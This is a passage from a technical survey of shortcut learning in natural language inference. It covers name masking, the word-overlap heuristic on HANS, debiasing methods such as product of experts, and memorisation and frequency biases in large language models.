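Panenghat and colleagues applied numbered tags to a third transfer, from MNLI to MedNLI, and found almost no change (51.47% without masking, 51.57% with it). They suspect this is because the tagger looks for entities such as people and organisations, while hospital notes are full of diseases and symptoms. If most medical nouns stayed visible, the result is weak evidence about whether hiding nouns improves transfer.

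Masking also raised Decomposable Attention's accuracy on MNLI itself, from 60.95% to 64.52% on the genres it was trained on and from 61.43% to 64.86% on new ones. ESIM's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on each. If masking worked by removing cues that help only in the training domain, it should have lowered accuracy on the training genres or left it unchanged. The similar gains suggest that the tags helped Decomposable Attention in some other way, perhaps by simplifying its vocabulary.

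### New links between tags and labels

A model can use a tag as a cue to the label, just as it can use a name. Panenghat and colleagues counted how often some of the most common tags in their masked training data occurred with each label, shown here as percentages.

| Label | All training data | person-c1 | person-e1 | date-e1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 55.05 | 62.39 | 52.52 | 57.70 |
| Disagree | 20.43 | 21.54 | 21.16 | 23.87 |
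| Discuss | 4.14 | 3.63 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Unrelated | 20.37 | 12.42 | 22.22 | 15.23 |

The tag "person-c1" raises the share of "agree" by 7 points and lowers that of "unrelated" by 8. This link is much weaker than the one between "American Author" and its label, but tags like it occur in far more pairs than any single name. Masking thus replaces many strong, rare cues with a few weak, common ones. Some of the new links may be legitimate, since an "e" tag marks a name missing from the claim.

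Name masking would not completely remove the "American Author" cue. A tagger may replace "American", but "author" is an ordinary noun and stays in the text unless the scheme also masks word senses.

Masking also doesn't help much with articles that report a story without endorsing it. When Panenghat and colleagues sampled the masked model's errors, the largest group (46%) was wrong "agree" predictions, and in 84% of those the correct label was "discuss". In one example, the headline says that HP will split into two companies, but the article attributes the news to the *Wall Street Journal* and treats it as a rumour. A model can't use company and newspaper names to tell a rumour from a confirmation, whether the names are visible or masked.

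### BERT transferred worse with masked names

Mithun and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT and a more detailed tagger, FIGER, which can label a person as an author or an actor. They kept the numbering. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | FEVER → FEVER | FEVER → FNC | FNC → FNC | FNC → FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unmasked | 94.15 | 68.93 | 96.39 | 73.21 |
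| BERT, masked | 91.97 | 54.27 | 96.22 | 62.99 |
| Masked student with unmasked teacher | 89.42 | 73.14 | 98.89 | 74.58 |

Masking alone lowered transfer by 14.7 points in one direction and 10.2 in the other. Mithun and colleagues think masking discards too much information. For example, replacing "China" with a tag for countries hides that the text is about Asia.

But lost information should also have hurt BERT in its own domain, where masking lowered its score by only 2.2 points on FEVER and 0.2 on FNC. A better explanation may be that the masked model learned new cues from the tags that didn't transfer. Detailed tags could easily supply such cues. In an example from Mithun and colleagues' second 2021 paper, "J. R. R. Tolkien" becomes "authorC1", which would preserve any link between authors and a label.

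The same example shows how tagging errors break matches. J. R. R. Tolkien also appears in the evidence as just "Tolkien", and the detailed tagger gives this mention a separate tag, "authorE1", as if he were a different author. It also tags Gimli, a dwarf, as a location. BERT can connect "Tolkien" with "J. R. R. Tolkien" when it reads the names, so replacing them with tags may remove more matches than it adds for BERT.

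Two rows in the first BERT paper are mislabeled. They are presented as results for "BERT Delex" with the 2019 numbered tags, with and without word senses, but all eight figures are identical to the Decomposable Attention results. In the second paper, Mithun and colleagues reprint one of these rows under the right name. They chose the detailed tagger because they said it gave the best cross-domain results among the masked BERT models, but they were comparing BERT with a much smaller network. How BERT alone transfers with the simpler numbered tags remains unknown.

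### A masked student with an unmasked teacher

To limit the damage from masking, Mithun and colleagues trained two BERT models together, a student on the masked text and a teacher on the original. They used two kinds of loss.

- A classification loss for each model penalises a low probability for the correct label.
- A consistency loss penalises differences between the two models' label scores. It is the average of the squared differences.

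Suppose the teacher gives three labels the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first label is correct. If all terms count equally, the total loss is

−ln 0.5 − ln 0.7 + (0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.69 + 0.36 + 0.02 = 1.07

The consistency loss gives the student information that the correct label alone does not contain. Here, for example, it favours the second label over the third. The teacher's scores depend on the names, so the student can learn something from the names indirectly. Only the student is needed after training.

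The student beat unmasked BERT by 4.2 points when trained on FEVER and tested on FNC, and by 1.4 points when trained on FNC and tested on FEVER. Both differences were statistically significant, although 73.14% on FNC is only about a point above what a model would score by always giving the same answer.

We can't tell how much of this improvement comes from masking. Mithun and colleagues note that the consistency loss may simply act as regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Training a student and teacher that both read unmasked text would have tested this, but the study didn't include such a pair.

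### Group learning

The second 2021 paper partly answers this question. Its method, which Mithun and colleagues call group learning, trains four BERT students together, each on a different version of the data. One trains on the original text, one on text with the 2019 numbered tags, and two on text with FIGER tags, one broad ("location") and one specific ("city"). A consistency loss connects each of the six pairs of students. After training, the method keeps only the best student.

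| Model | FEVER → FNC, alone | FEVER → FNC, group | FNC → FEVER, alone | FNC → FEVER, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini BERT | 69.50 | 73.06 | 54.11 | 74.46 |
| BERT, cased | 66.68 | 75.37 | 73.78 | 75.51 |
| BERT, uncased | 64.21 | 73.61 | 76.59 | 77.67 |

Hiding names and nouns significantly improved transfer from FEVER to FNC for all three models, but only Mini BERT improved significantly from FNC to FEVER. The two larger models also lost about 6 points on FEVER itself.

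When the training data was FEVER, the method kept the student given unmasked text, so the gains of 4 to 9 points on FNC came from models whose input included every name. When the training data was FNC, the method usually kept the student given the 2019 numbered tags. Mithun and colleagues suggest that FNC's smaller training set makes overfitting to names more likely, and that its long articles still contain enough information after masking.

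So transfer from FEVER to FNC can improve without hiding names from the final model. Masking may still have helped during training, because a student trained to agree with others whose input has no names benefits less from relying on them. But a group of four students all trained on the original text might have done as well. As with the teacher and student, that comparison is missing.

### Masking in newer models

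Later work has moved masking to other stages. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) masked names during pretraining, before a model has learned anything about them. They replaced names with numbered placeholders in up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, trained small language models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and compared each with a counterpart trained on the original text. After further training on FEVER, which was also masked for the masked models, all seven masked models had higher F1 scores than their counterparts, by 6.5 to 9.8 points. On RTE, an older entailment dataset, the one pair tested scored 66.5% with masking and 62.8% without.

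These are in-domain results, so they don't show that masking improves transfer. They also concern a different use of names. In one FEVER example, the evidence doesn't settle the claim that Taylor Swift wrote a song about artificial intelligence. The ordinary model answered "false", while the masked model correctly answered "not enough information". The ordinary model may have relied on what it had learned about Swift in pretraining, rather than on a link between her name and a label.

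Cohen and colleagues also tried replacing names with random names of the same type. FEVER scores were 77.1 with ordinary pretraining, 79.2 with random names and 81.4 with numbered placeholders. Breaking the link between names and facts gave about half of the gain. The rest could come from matching repeated mentions consistently, if the random replacement gave them different names, but the paper doesn't specify whether it did.

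Restoring the real names at test time lowered a masked model's FEVER score from 93.8 to 89.6, which is still higher than the 87.5 scored by the best ordinary model in the main comparison. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the model was trained, as in group learning.

Masking only at test time usually lowers scores. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, hid names from five prompted models on eleven benchmarks, none of them an inference dataset. On a set of long reasoning puzzles, GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original names, 0.70 with numbered tags, 0.58 with plain categories and 0.52 with a single marker for every name. The three kinds of masking rank in the same order as in the 2019 study, but the unmasked text ranks differently. Each puzzle mentions names 67 times on average but has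 only about nine different ones, so a model needs to tell them apart. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which requires the original names, because these can't be recovered from plain categories.

Numbered tags don't help in every task. Sage and Greco (2026), in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, trained RoBERTa to judge how clearly US presidents answered interview questions. Over three runs, its average F1 score was 0.585 without masking, 0.570 with plain person tags and 0.566 with numbered ones. These differences are small, and Sage and Greco did not test whether masking helps with new speakers or sources. But the result makes sense if judging evasiveness depends little on matching names.

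### What masking shows about the cause

The masking results don't support the view that noun identity is the main cause of poor transfer between FEVER and FNC. On FNC, even with numbered tags, Decomposable Attention trained on FEVER scored 12.3 points below the version trained on FNC, compared with 20.1 points without masking. On FEVER, the gap shrank from 42.3 points to 35.8. Part of this narrowing came from models scoring lower on the dataset they were trained on. BERT transferred worse when names were masked, so its results provide no evidence that noun identity was the problem.

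A cleaner test would swap each name for another real one in both texts, which adds no artificial tags and doesn't mark which names match. None of these studies did this for FEVER and FNC, but Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, did something similar within SNLI and MNLI. They replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives shared by the premise and hypothesis, using the same new word in both places. A language model had to assign the new word at least as high a probability as the old one in each sentence. The swap preserves overlap and grammar, and nearly all the pairs they checked by hand kept their label.

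Average accuracy on the altered pairs stayed close to accuracy on the originals, so the models did not depend heavily on the original words. But accuracy fell when Zgreabăn and colleagues counted an original pair as correct only if the model also labelled enough of its variants correctly. Suppose a model labels 90% of variants correctly and each pair has 20 of them. It gets every variant right for 90% of pairs if its errors all fall on the same tenth of the pairs, but for only about 12% (0.9²⁰) if they fall at random.

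The drop therefore means that, for many pairs, the model gets some variants right and others wrong. Word choice can change an individual answer even when overlap stays the same. Swapping verbs caused more trouble than swapping nouns, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nouns are the models' main weakness.

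## Can other changes to training weaken the overlap rule?

Masking should do little to weaken the overlap rule because it leaves most word overlap in place. Removing BERT's word-matching heads fails because the correct solution also depends on them. Most attempts to weaken the rule therefore change the training. Some add pairs that break the rule or give less weight to pairs that fit it, and others use more pretraining or longer fine-tuning. All of these can raise scores on HANS, but few studies have tested whether they also help on ordinary text from a new domain.

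### Adding pairs that break the rule

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs to MNLI's training data, using the same thirty templates as HANS but none of its pairs. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy hardly changed (84.4%, up from 84.1%).

To check whether BERT had simply memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues retrained it five times, each time withholding six of the thirty templates and testing on those six. BERT got 100% on subject-object swaps and 84% on misleading relative clauses without having trained on either template, but it failed completely on passives. When the added data contained only passives that entail the hypothesis, BERT predicted entailment for all the withheld passives too, and when it contained only passives that don't, BERT predicted non-entailment for all the withheld ones. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, associating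 the passive itself with one label.

McCoy and colleagues also took the model trained on all thirty templates and tested it on the comparative sentences about cats and dogs. Accuracy on non-entailments rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. They suggest the gain was smaller for long sentences because most HANS sentences are short. If so, much of the gain depends on how closely a test resembles the added pairs.

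Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer pairs and made them from MNLI sentences. Their best method takes a hypothesis, swaps its subject and object, and labels the result as not following from the original. For example, it pairs the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection." The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent with and without 1,215 such pairs, about 0.3% of the training data.

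| Test | MNLI alone | With swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 84 | 84 |
| HANS overlap, non-entailments | 28 | 73 |
| – subject-object swaps | 19 | 100 |
| – relative clauses | 33 | 83 |
| – passives | 1 | 13 |
| HANS overlap, entailments | 96 | 77 |
| HANS subsequence, non-entailments | 5 | 23 |
| HANS constituent, non-entailments | 13 | 18 |

The improvement on relative clauses is the most interesting result because the added pairs were designed to teach only swaps. Min and colleagues say it supports the earlier view that BERT has the grammatical information but learns little from MNLI about how to use it. Passives may be an exception, with BERT not having learned enough about them in pretraining.

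However, every added pair had high overlap and the same label, so BERT also learned to answer "entailment" less often. Averaged over the two labels, accuracy on the overlap templates rose from 62% to 75%. This 13-point gain is a better measure of what BERT learned than the 45-point gain on non-entailments. Min and colleagues tested only on MNLI and HANS, so their results don't show whether the swapped pairs help with ordinary text from other sources.

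### Training beside a model that knows only the shortcut

In the second approach, researchers first build a small model that can use only the shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (*Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, 2019) used a linear classifier for HANS, with features such as the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. They then trained BERT in combination with this classifier and tested BERT alone. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, 2019) independently proposed much the same method but trained both models at the same time.

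The method is called a product of experts because it multiplies the two models' probabilities. If the shortcut model gives label k the probability bₖ and the main model gives it pₖ, the combined probability is

cₖ = bₖpₖ ÷ Σⱼ bⱼpⱼ

Training lowers −ln c for the correct label, but adjusts the main model only through its own part of the product. For each pair, the push on the main model's score for label k is

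push = (1 if k is correct, otherwise 0) − cₖ

Ordinary training has pₖ in place of cₖ. Suppose two pairs both have full overlap, and the premise entails the hypothesis in only one of them. The shortcut model gives both pairs 0.90 for entailment and 0.05 for each other label. The main model, early in training, gives both 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The combined probability of entailment is

(0.90 × 0.40) ÷ (0.90 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.30) = 0.36 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 0.92

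| Push on the main model's entailment score | Pair that fits the rule | Pair that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 − 0.40 = +0.60 | 0 − 0.40 = −0.40 |
| Product of experts | 1 − 0.92 = +0.08 | 0 − 0.92 = −0.92 |

With the product of experts, the pair that the shortcut already solves has about an eighth of its usual influence, while the exception has more than twice as much as usual. MNLI has about 8.3 pairs that fit the rule for each one that breaks it. In ordinary training, those 8.3 pairs together push the model towards "entailment" with a strength of about 5.0, and the exception pushes it away with a strength of about 0.4. With the product of experts, these strengths are about 0.6 and 0.9, so full overlap no longer pulls the main model towards "entailment".

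A simpler method multiplies each pair's loss by 1 − b, using the value of b for the correct label. This weight is 0.10 for the first pair and 0.95 for the second, if the second pair's correct label is neutral. Debiased focal loss, the second method from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, squares this weight. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Study | Training | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
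| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 62.4 | 84.2 |
| Clark and colleagues | Product of experts | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| Clark and colleagues | Simple weighting | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 61.9 | 84.5 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Product of experts | 66.3 | 84.2 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Debiased focal loss | 69.3 | 84.0 |

Accuracy rises by 4 to 7 points on HANS and falls by up to about 1 point on MNLI. Clark and colleagues find such a drop unsurprising, because the shortcut helps on the dataset it comes from. Another possible problem, they add, is that the method effectively shrinks the training set, since the model has less to learn from pairs the shortcut solves. They also saw large differences between runs. With debiased focal loss, accuracy on the overlap non-entailments rose from 49% to 71%, but on the subsequence non-entailments it reached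 only 24%, up from 7%.

### Does the gain reach other datasets?

Protecting a model against one cue does not protect it against another. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained BERT alongside a hypothesis-only classifier. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points on MNLI pairs where the hypothesis alone is misleading, but HANS accuracy was 60.4%, slightly below the ordinary model's. Training with both shortcut models improved accuracy on both tests.

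They then ran the broadest test of transfer for this approach, training BERT on SNLI and testing it on 12 other datasets. The product of experts raised accuracy on all ten datasets outside MNLI by 0.2 to 3.8 points, with an average gain of 1.1. It lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the two MNLI sets, where the cues from SNLI still work.

These gains are small, and choosing how strongly to apply the method required labelled data from each new dataset. The shortcut model in this test also seems to have used only the hypothesis. The result is therefore modest evidence that weakening hypothesis cues helps in new domains, and it provides little evidence about word overlap.

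### When no one has named the shortcut

Researchers can build a shortcut model only if they know which shortcut to give it. Other methods use a model's mistakes instead. Just Train Twice, for example, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the pairs the first got wrong.

In Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 comparison of these approaches, BERT scored 52.4% on HANS with ordinary training, 58.2% with Just Train Twice and 63.8% with a product of experts. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports a similar gap, with 69.8% for a product of experts designed for a specified shortcut and 62.3% for a method that uses six adversary models without specifying the shortcut. But specifying the shortcut isn't always an advantage. In Min and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, the best HANS score was 74%, from a 2019 method that uses a small recurrent network to identify difficult pairs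 and gives them extra weight.

Ravuru and Srivastava find the cues automatically and use them to balance the training data. For each cue that their edits confirm, they group the training pairs by label and by whether the cue is present, then take the same number from each group. One way to use the balanced data is to retrain only the model's last layer. The full procedure raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points. If retraining the last layer is enough, the earlier layers must already contain some of the information needed to avoid the shortcut.

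### Removing one cue can expose another

Alavi's main contribution is a theory of what happens when training removes only some of a model's shortcuts. In a simple linear model with two labels, each cue has a strength, and the model labels an example correctly when this margin is positive:

margin = strength of the real evidence + cues favouring the right label − cues favouring the wrong label

For the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care", word overlap favours the wrong answer, entailment, but the missing negation favours the right one. Suppose the real evidence has strength 1.0, overlap 1.5 and the negation cue 0.8. The margin is 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, so the model is right. If training removes only the negation cue, the margin falls to −0.5 and the model gets the pair wrong.

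For a pair where both cues mislead, the same change raises the margin from −1.3 to −0.5. Alavi proves that, in this model, accuracy on the worst-affected group never falls as training removes more cues, although other groups can get worse. Experiments with image classifiers showed the same pattern. Performance on HANS fell slightly after Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues targeted hypothesis cues, which would fit the theory, but the fall is so small that it could be due to chance.

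The theory also predicts that if automatically generated edits accidentally change the correct label, the model gives less weight to the real evidence, and any shortcut that training has not removed gains influence. If the real evidence is right 95% of the time and one remaining shortcut is right 90% of the time, the linear model starts to fail on examples where the shortcut misleads once more than about 5.6% of the edited data is mislabeled.

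### More pretraining and longer training

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) improved HANS scores without targeting the overlap rule, by training encoders on MNLI for up to 20 passes through the data instead of the usual three or four. The table gives percent accuracy on HANS, and on PAWS for models trained on the Quora questions. PAWS contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

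| Model | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT, base | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT, large | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa, base | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, large | 77.1 | 39.5 |

Larger models, more pretraining and longer training all improved accuracy on HANS considerably. BERT's MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. A researcher who stops training when MNLI accuracy levels off will therefore miss much of the gain from longer training.

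Tu and colleagues think pretrained models do better because they learn more from the few exceptions to the overlap rule in MNLI. To test this, they removed non-entailments from the training data, starting with those that had the highest overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most pretrained models did no better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect.

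But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, and Tu and colleagues count only 727 non-entailments with full overlap. (McCoy and colleagues count 261, perhaps because the two groups matched words differently.) Most of the removed pairs therefore had only partial overlap, and these evidently also help keep a model from treating overlap as proof of entailment.

The PAWS column shows that gains on HANS can fail to carry over to other tests. Pretraining hardly helped on PAWS, although the Quora data also contain some exceptions. PAWS sentences are longer and more varied, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 pairs from each test, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. HANS may be easy to learn from a few relevant examples.

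Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT's score on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% and RoBERTa's from 42.6% to 51.7%. Most of BERT's gain disappeared when Tu and colleagues removed the exceptions to the overlap rule from the Quora data, so the extra datasets mainly helped BERT learn from those exceptions. On HANS, the same approach raised BERT's score from 62.5% to 68.2% but did not help RoBERTa.

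### Training on only a few examples

Fine-tuning on only a few hundred examples per label can still teach a model the overlap rule, though less fine-tuning might be expected to preserve more of what it learned in pretraining. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) turned each pair into a sentence with a gap and had RoBERTa fill it with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Without any training on NLI, the model scored 62.6% on HANS and 51.1% on MNLI. After training on 512 examples of each label, it scored 84.3% on MNLI but only 54.8% on HANS, and its median accuracy on non-entailed pairs with word overlap fell below 10%.

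A random MNLI sample of this size would contain only about one exception to the overlap rule. Utama and colleagues found that the decline depended more on the number of examples than on the number of training steps.

Their remedy adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values:

loss = α × (ordinary loss) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a current weight, θᵢ* is its pretrained value, and α and λ control the strength of the penalty. HANS accuracy rose from 54.8% to 60.2%, while MNLI accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The penalty also improved results by 5 to 8 points on PAWS and a word-order test for SNLI, so its benefit isn't specific to HANS. But these tests also target word overlap, and none of the three measures performance on ordinary text from a new domain.

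### Averaging over edits at test time

A more recent method leaves the trained model unchanged and alters its input. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, make several versions of each test item that differ only in the shortcut, then average the model's predictions:

final probability = Σₛ wₛ × (model's probability when the shortcut has value s)

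The weights wₛ sum to 1. In one task, Matton and colleagues had six language models judge whether a maths solution is correct. The shortcut was a user's stated opinion of the solution, which usually matched the label in the training data. They reversed this relationship for the test and measured how often a model ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. The average rose from 0.06 to 0.73 when the models learned to predict the whole text, and from 0.08 to 0.68 when they learned to predict only the label.

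Matton and colleagues did not test the method on NLI. It would be harder to apply to word overlap, because an opinion is a separate sentence that anyone can replace, while lowering the overlap means rewording the premise or hypothesis. Suppose a model gives a false hypothesis a 0.65 probability of entailment when every word matches, and 0.03 after an edit that keeps the meaning but changes most of the words. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 0.34, so the model would correctly reject the hypothesis. But the same edit could make the model miss a true entailment, since models already do worse on entailments with little overlap.

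Averaging also can't supply information that the model doesn't use. A model that ignores word order gives "The actor paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the actor" the same score. Replacing "doctor" with "physician" in both sentences leaves their scores equal, and so does averaging over any number of such replacements.

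## Do large language models still use these cues?

A model fine-tuned on MNLI can learn shortcuts from MNLI's labelled pairs. A prompted language model has not been fitted to a single inference dataset. Its training may have included some inference pairs, but most of its behaviour comes from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Pretraining doesn't link names to entailment labels, but it teaches the model a lot about the people and places those names refer to, and this knowledge can also lead to wrong answers.

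### Believing the hypothesis

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave an early and detailed account of this problem in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, which are all now several generations old, so the figures do not describe current models.

The test pairs came from Levy/Holt, a dataset in which each statement joins two nouns or names with a verb phrase. Both statements in a pair contain the same two nouns, and the entailment holds in only one direction. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", but not the reverse. Matching the nouns therefore doesn't help predict the label.

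The main experiment, the random-premise test, had three steps.

1. Show the model the hypothesis alone and ask whether it is true, false or unknown. McKenna and colleagues took "true" as a sign that the model had met the statement in pretraining.
2. Replace the verb phrase in the premise with a random one that fits the same kinds of noun. The premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" becomes "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis remains "George Bush is a politician from Texas".
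3. Compare how often the model answers "entailment" for hypotheses it called true and for the rest.

The new premise rarely supports the hypothesis (a manual check found that 9.6% of the new pairs were accidental entailments), so nearly every answer of "entailment" is wrong. GPT-3.5 gave this answer for 41.3% of the hypotheses it classified as true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered both of its percentages slightly but left the ratio at 2.2.

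LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so McKenna and colleagues conclude that pretraining causes the bias. However, the test compares two different groups of hypotheses. Those that a model labels true on their own may also be simpler or more general than the others, which could make the model more likely to label them as entailed. A better test changes only the names in each statement.

### Names as an index to memory

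McKenna and colleagues next replaced the nouns in the original pairs, using the same new nouns in both texts. "India exports tons of rice" and "India exports rice" became statements about "location X" and "food Y", or about a real place and food chosen at random. The real replacements came from either the rarest 5% or the most common 5% of names in a large news collection. The label and the word overlap between the two texts stay the same, so any change in the answers must come from the identity of the nouns.

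The table gives recall, the percentage of true entailments that the model accepted. The last two columns give accuracy, which can be calculated from the reported precision and recall because the two labels are equally common.

| Model | Recall, original names | Recall, types | Recall, rare names | Recall, common names | Accuracy, original names | Accuracy, common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
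| LLaMA-65B | 68.4 | 66.9 | 63.8 | 53.7 | 67.4 | 63.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3 | 75.7 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 68.3 | 65.1 |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2 | 50.8 | 58.7 | 52.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 |

Recall fell in every case, by as much as 37 points for GPT-3.5. McKenna and colleagues attribute the drop to names acting as indexes to memorised statements. Given "India" and "rice", the model retrieves memorised statements about India's rice exports, which make it more likely to accept the hypothesis. With other names, it has no such statements to retrieve.

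The effect looks smaller in accuracy than in recall. With the original names, GPT-3.5 accepted about 92 of 100 entailments and 56 of 100 non-entailments. With common names, it accepted about 55 and 25. The main change was that it answered "entailment" less often, whether or not that was correct, so its accuracy fell by only 3 points. The index explanation predicts this, since familiar names should encourage false acceptances as well as true ones. But the result doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that familiarity with a name makes a model less capable of new inferences about it. Another possibility is that the model rejects new statements about famous places because its training data makes them implausible.

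This use of names differs from the noun identity cue that a model can learn in fine-tuning. If a model learns to link "American Author" with a label, it favours that label in any sentence containing the phrase. A memory favours entailment only for particular statements, so "Google" would make the model more likely to predict entailment for the hypothesis "Google owns YouTube" but not for "Google owns Samsung". Balancing the labels for each name in a training set would remove the learned link but not the memory. In a new domain, the link often becomes useless, but a memory can affect the answer wherever the text mentions something the model has read about.

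The models did much worse when what they had memorized conflicted with the label. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where its belief about the hypothesis matched the label and 10.8 on the rest. Replacing names with types reduced this gap from 74 points to 48 for GPT-3.5 and from 48 to 12 for PaLM.

### Common verbs and rare verbs

McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, related to how common a phrase is. The three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false entailment when the premise's verb phrase was rarer than the hypothesis's. The researchers replaced names with entity types in this test to rule out the effect of memories about particular people and places.

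The bias often leads to the right answer, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones and a specific statement often entails a general one. For example, if someone sprints, they run. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, checked this against WordNet and found that the more general verb in a pair such as "whisper" and "talk" was on average about three times as common. They also found the pattern in inference datasets, although it is slight in MNLI. The verbs in MNLI's entailed hypotheses are about 5% more common than those in the premises, and the verbs in its other hypotheses are about 5% less common.

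The newer models tested had the same bias. Llama 3 70B scored 84.3 on Levy/Holt pairs where frequency predicts the right label and 70.6 where it predicts the wrong one. The score is the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect model and about 50 for guessing when the labels are balanced.

Fine-tuning on inference data widened the gap. Training on pairs built from a graph of entailments between verb phrases increased it from 12.3 to 22.7 points for Llama 3 8B. The model's score on pairs where frequency opposes the inference barely changed (61.7 before, 62.5 after), while its score on the other pairs rose by 11 points. Cheng and colleagues say that this training weakens inference in the direction that frequency opposes, but that description better fits training on MNLI, which lowered the score on the opposing pairs by about 3 points for both models they tested.

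### The same tests on Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek

The Edinburgh group behind these studies also repeated the random-premise test on newer models. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, measured the bias by subtraction:

bias = (% answered "entailment" when the model believes the hypothesis) − (% answered "entailment" otherwise)

The researchers compared direct answers with two remedies. One was a prompt whose worked examples analyse the premise, then the hypothesis, then the relation between them. The other was fine-tuning on 11,000 pairs, half of them entailments, made by putting random names into statements whose relation was already known. For example, "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" entails "Steve Jobs died in London", although both are false, so a model can't label the pair by recalling facts about Jobs.

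The table gives the bias (lower is better) and the area under the precision-recall curve on pairs with common replacement names (higher is better).

| Model | Bias, direct | Bias, step by step | Bias, fine-tuned | New names, direct | New names, step by step | New names, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 | 61.0 | 56.7 | 68.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 72.3 |
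| Llama 3 8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 69.6 | 67.3 | 76.7 |

These models still had the bias. When they answered directly, three of the four showed a larger bias than the 22.5-point gap between GPT-3.5's two percentages from 2023, although the two studies may have measured the bias slightly differently. Changing the names in the original Levy/Holt pairs also still lowered the scores of direct answers, by 3 to 9 points with rare names and 8 to 10 points with common ones.

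Fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs reduced the bias by more than half in every model and improved the scores on new names. Some of that improvement may come from the training pairs being close in form to Levy/Holt. On SNLI, whose sentences rarely contain names, the same fine-tuning changed the scores by less than a point. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the objects in SNLI's sentences, such as changing an apple to a book in both texts, the fine-tuned models scored 2 to 3 points higher.

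Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, tried to exploit the bias instead of removing it. Their method has the model rewrite a premise into several versions that the model takes to be true, asks the inference question about each version, and combines the answers. This reduces the influence of the model's beliefs about any one person or place.

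These studies cover open models with up to 70 billion parameters, none of them recent. They are good evidence that the bias persisted beyond the models of 2023, but they don't show how large it is in the strongest models of late 2026.

### What newer models score on HANS

HANS tests word overlap more directly. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, GPT-4o scored 82% on it without worked examples, compared with 52% for a BERT trained on MNLI and 76% for crowd workers in the original HANS study. But the 82% is an average over entailments and non-entailments. GPT-4o's accuracy on the non-entailments, where the overlap rule fails, could be as low as 64% if it accepted every true entailment.

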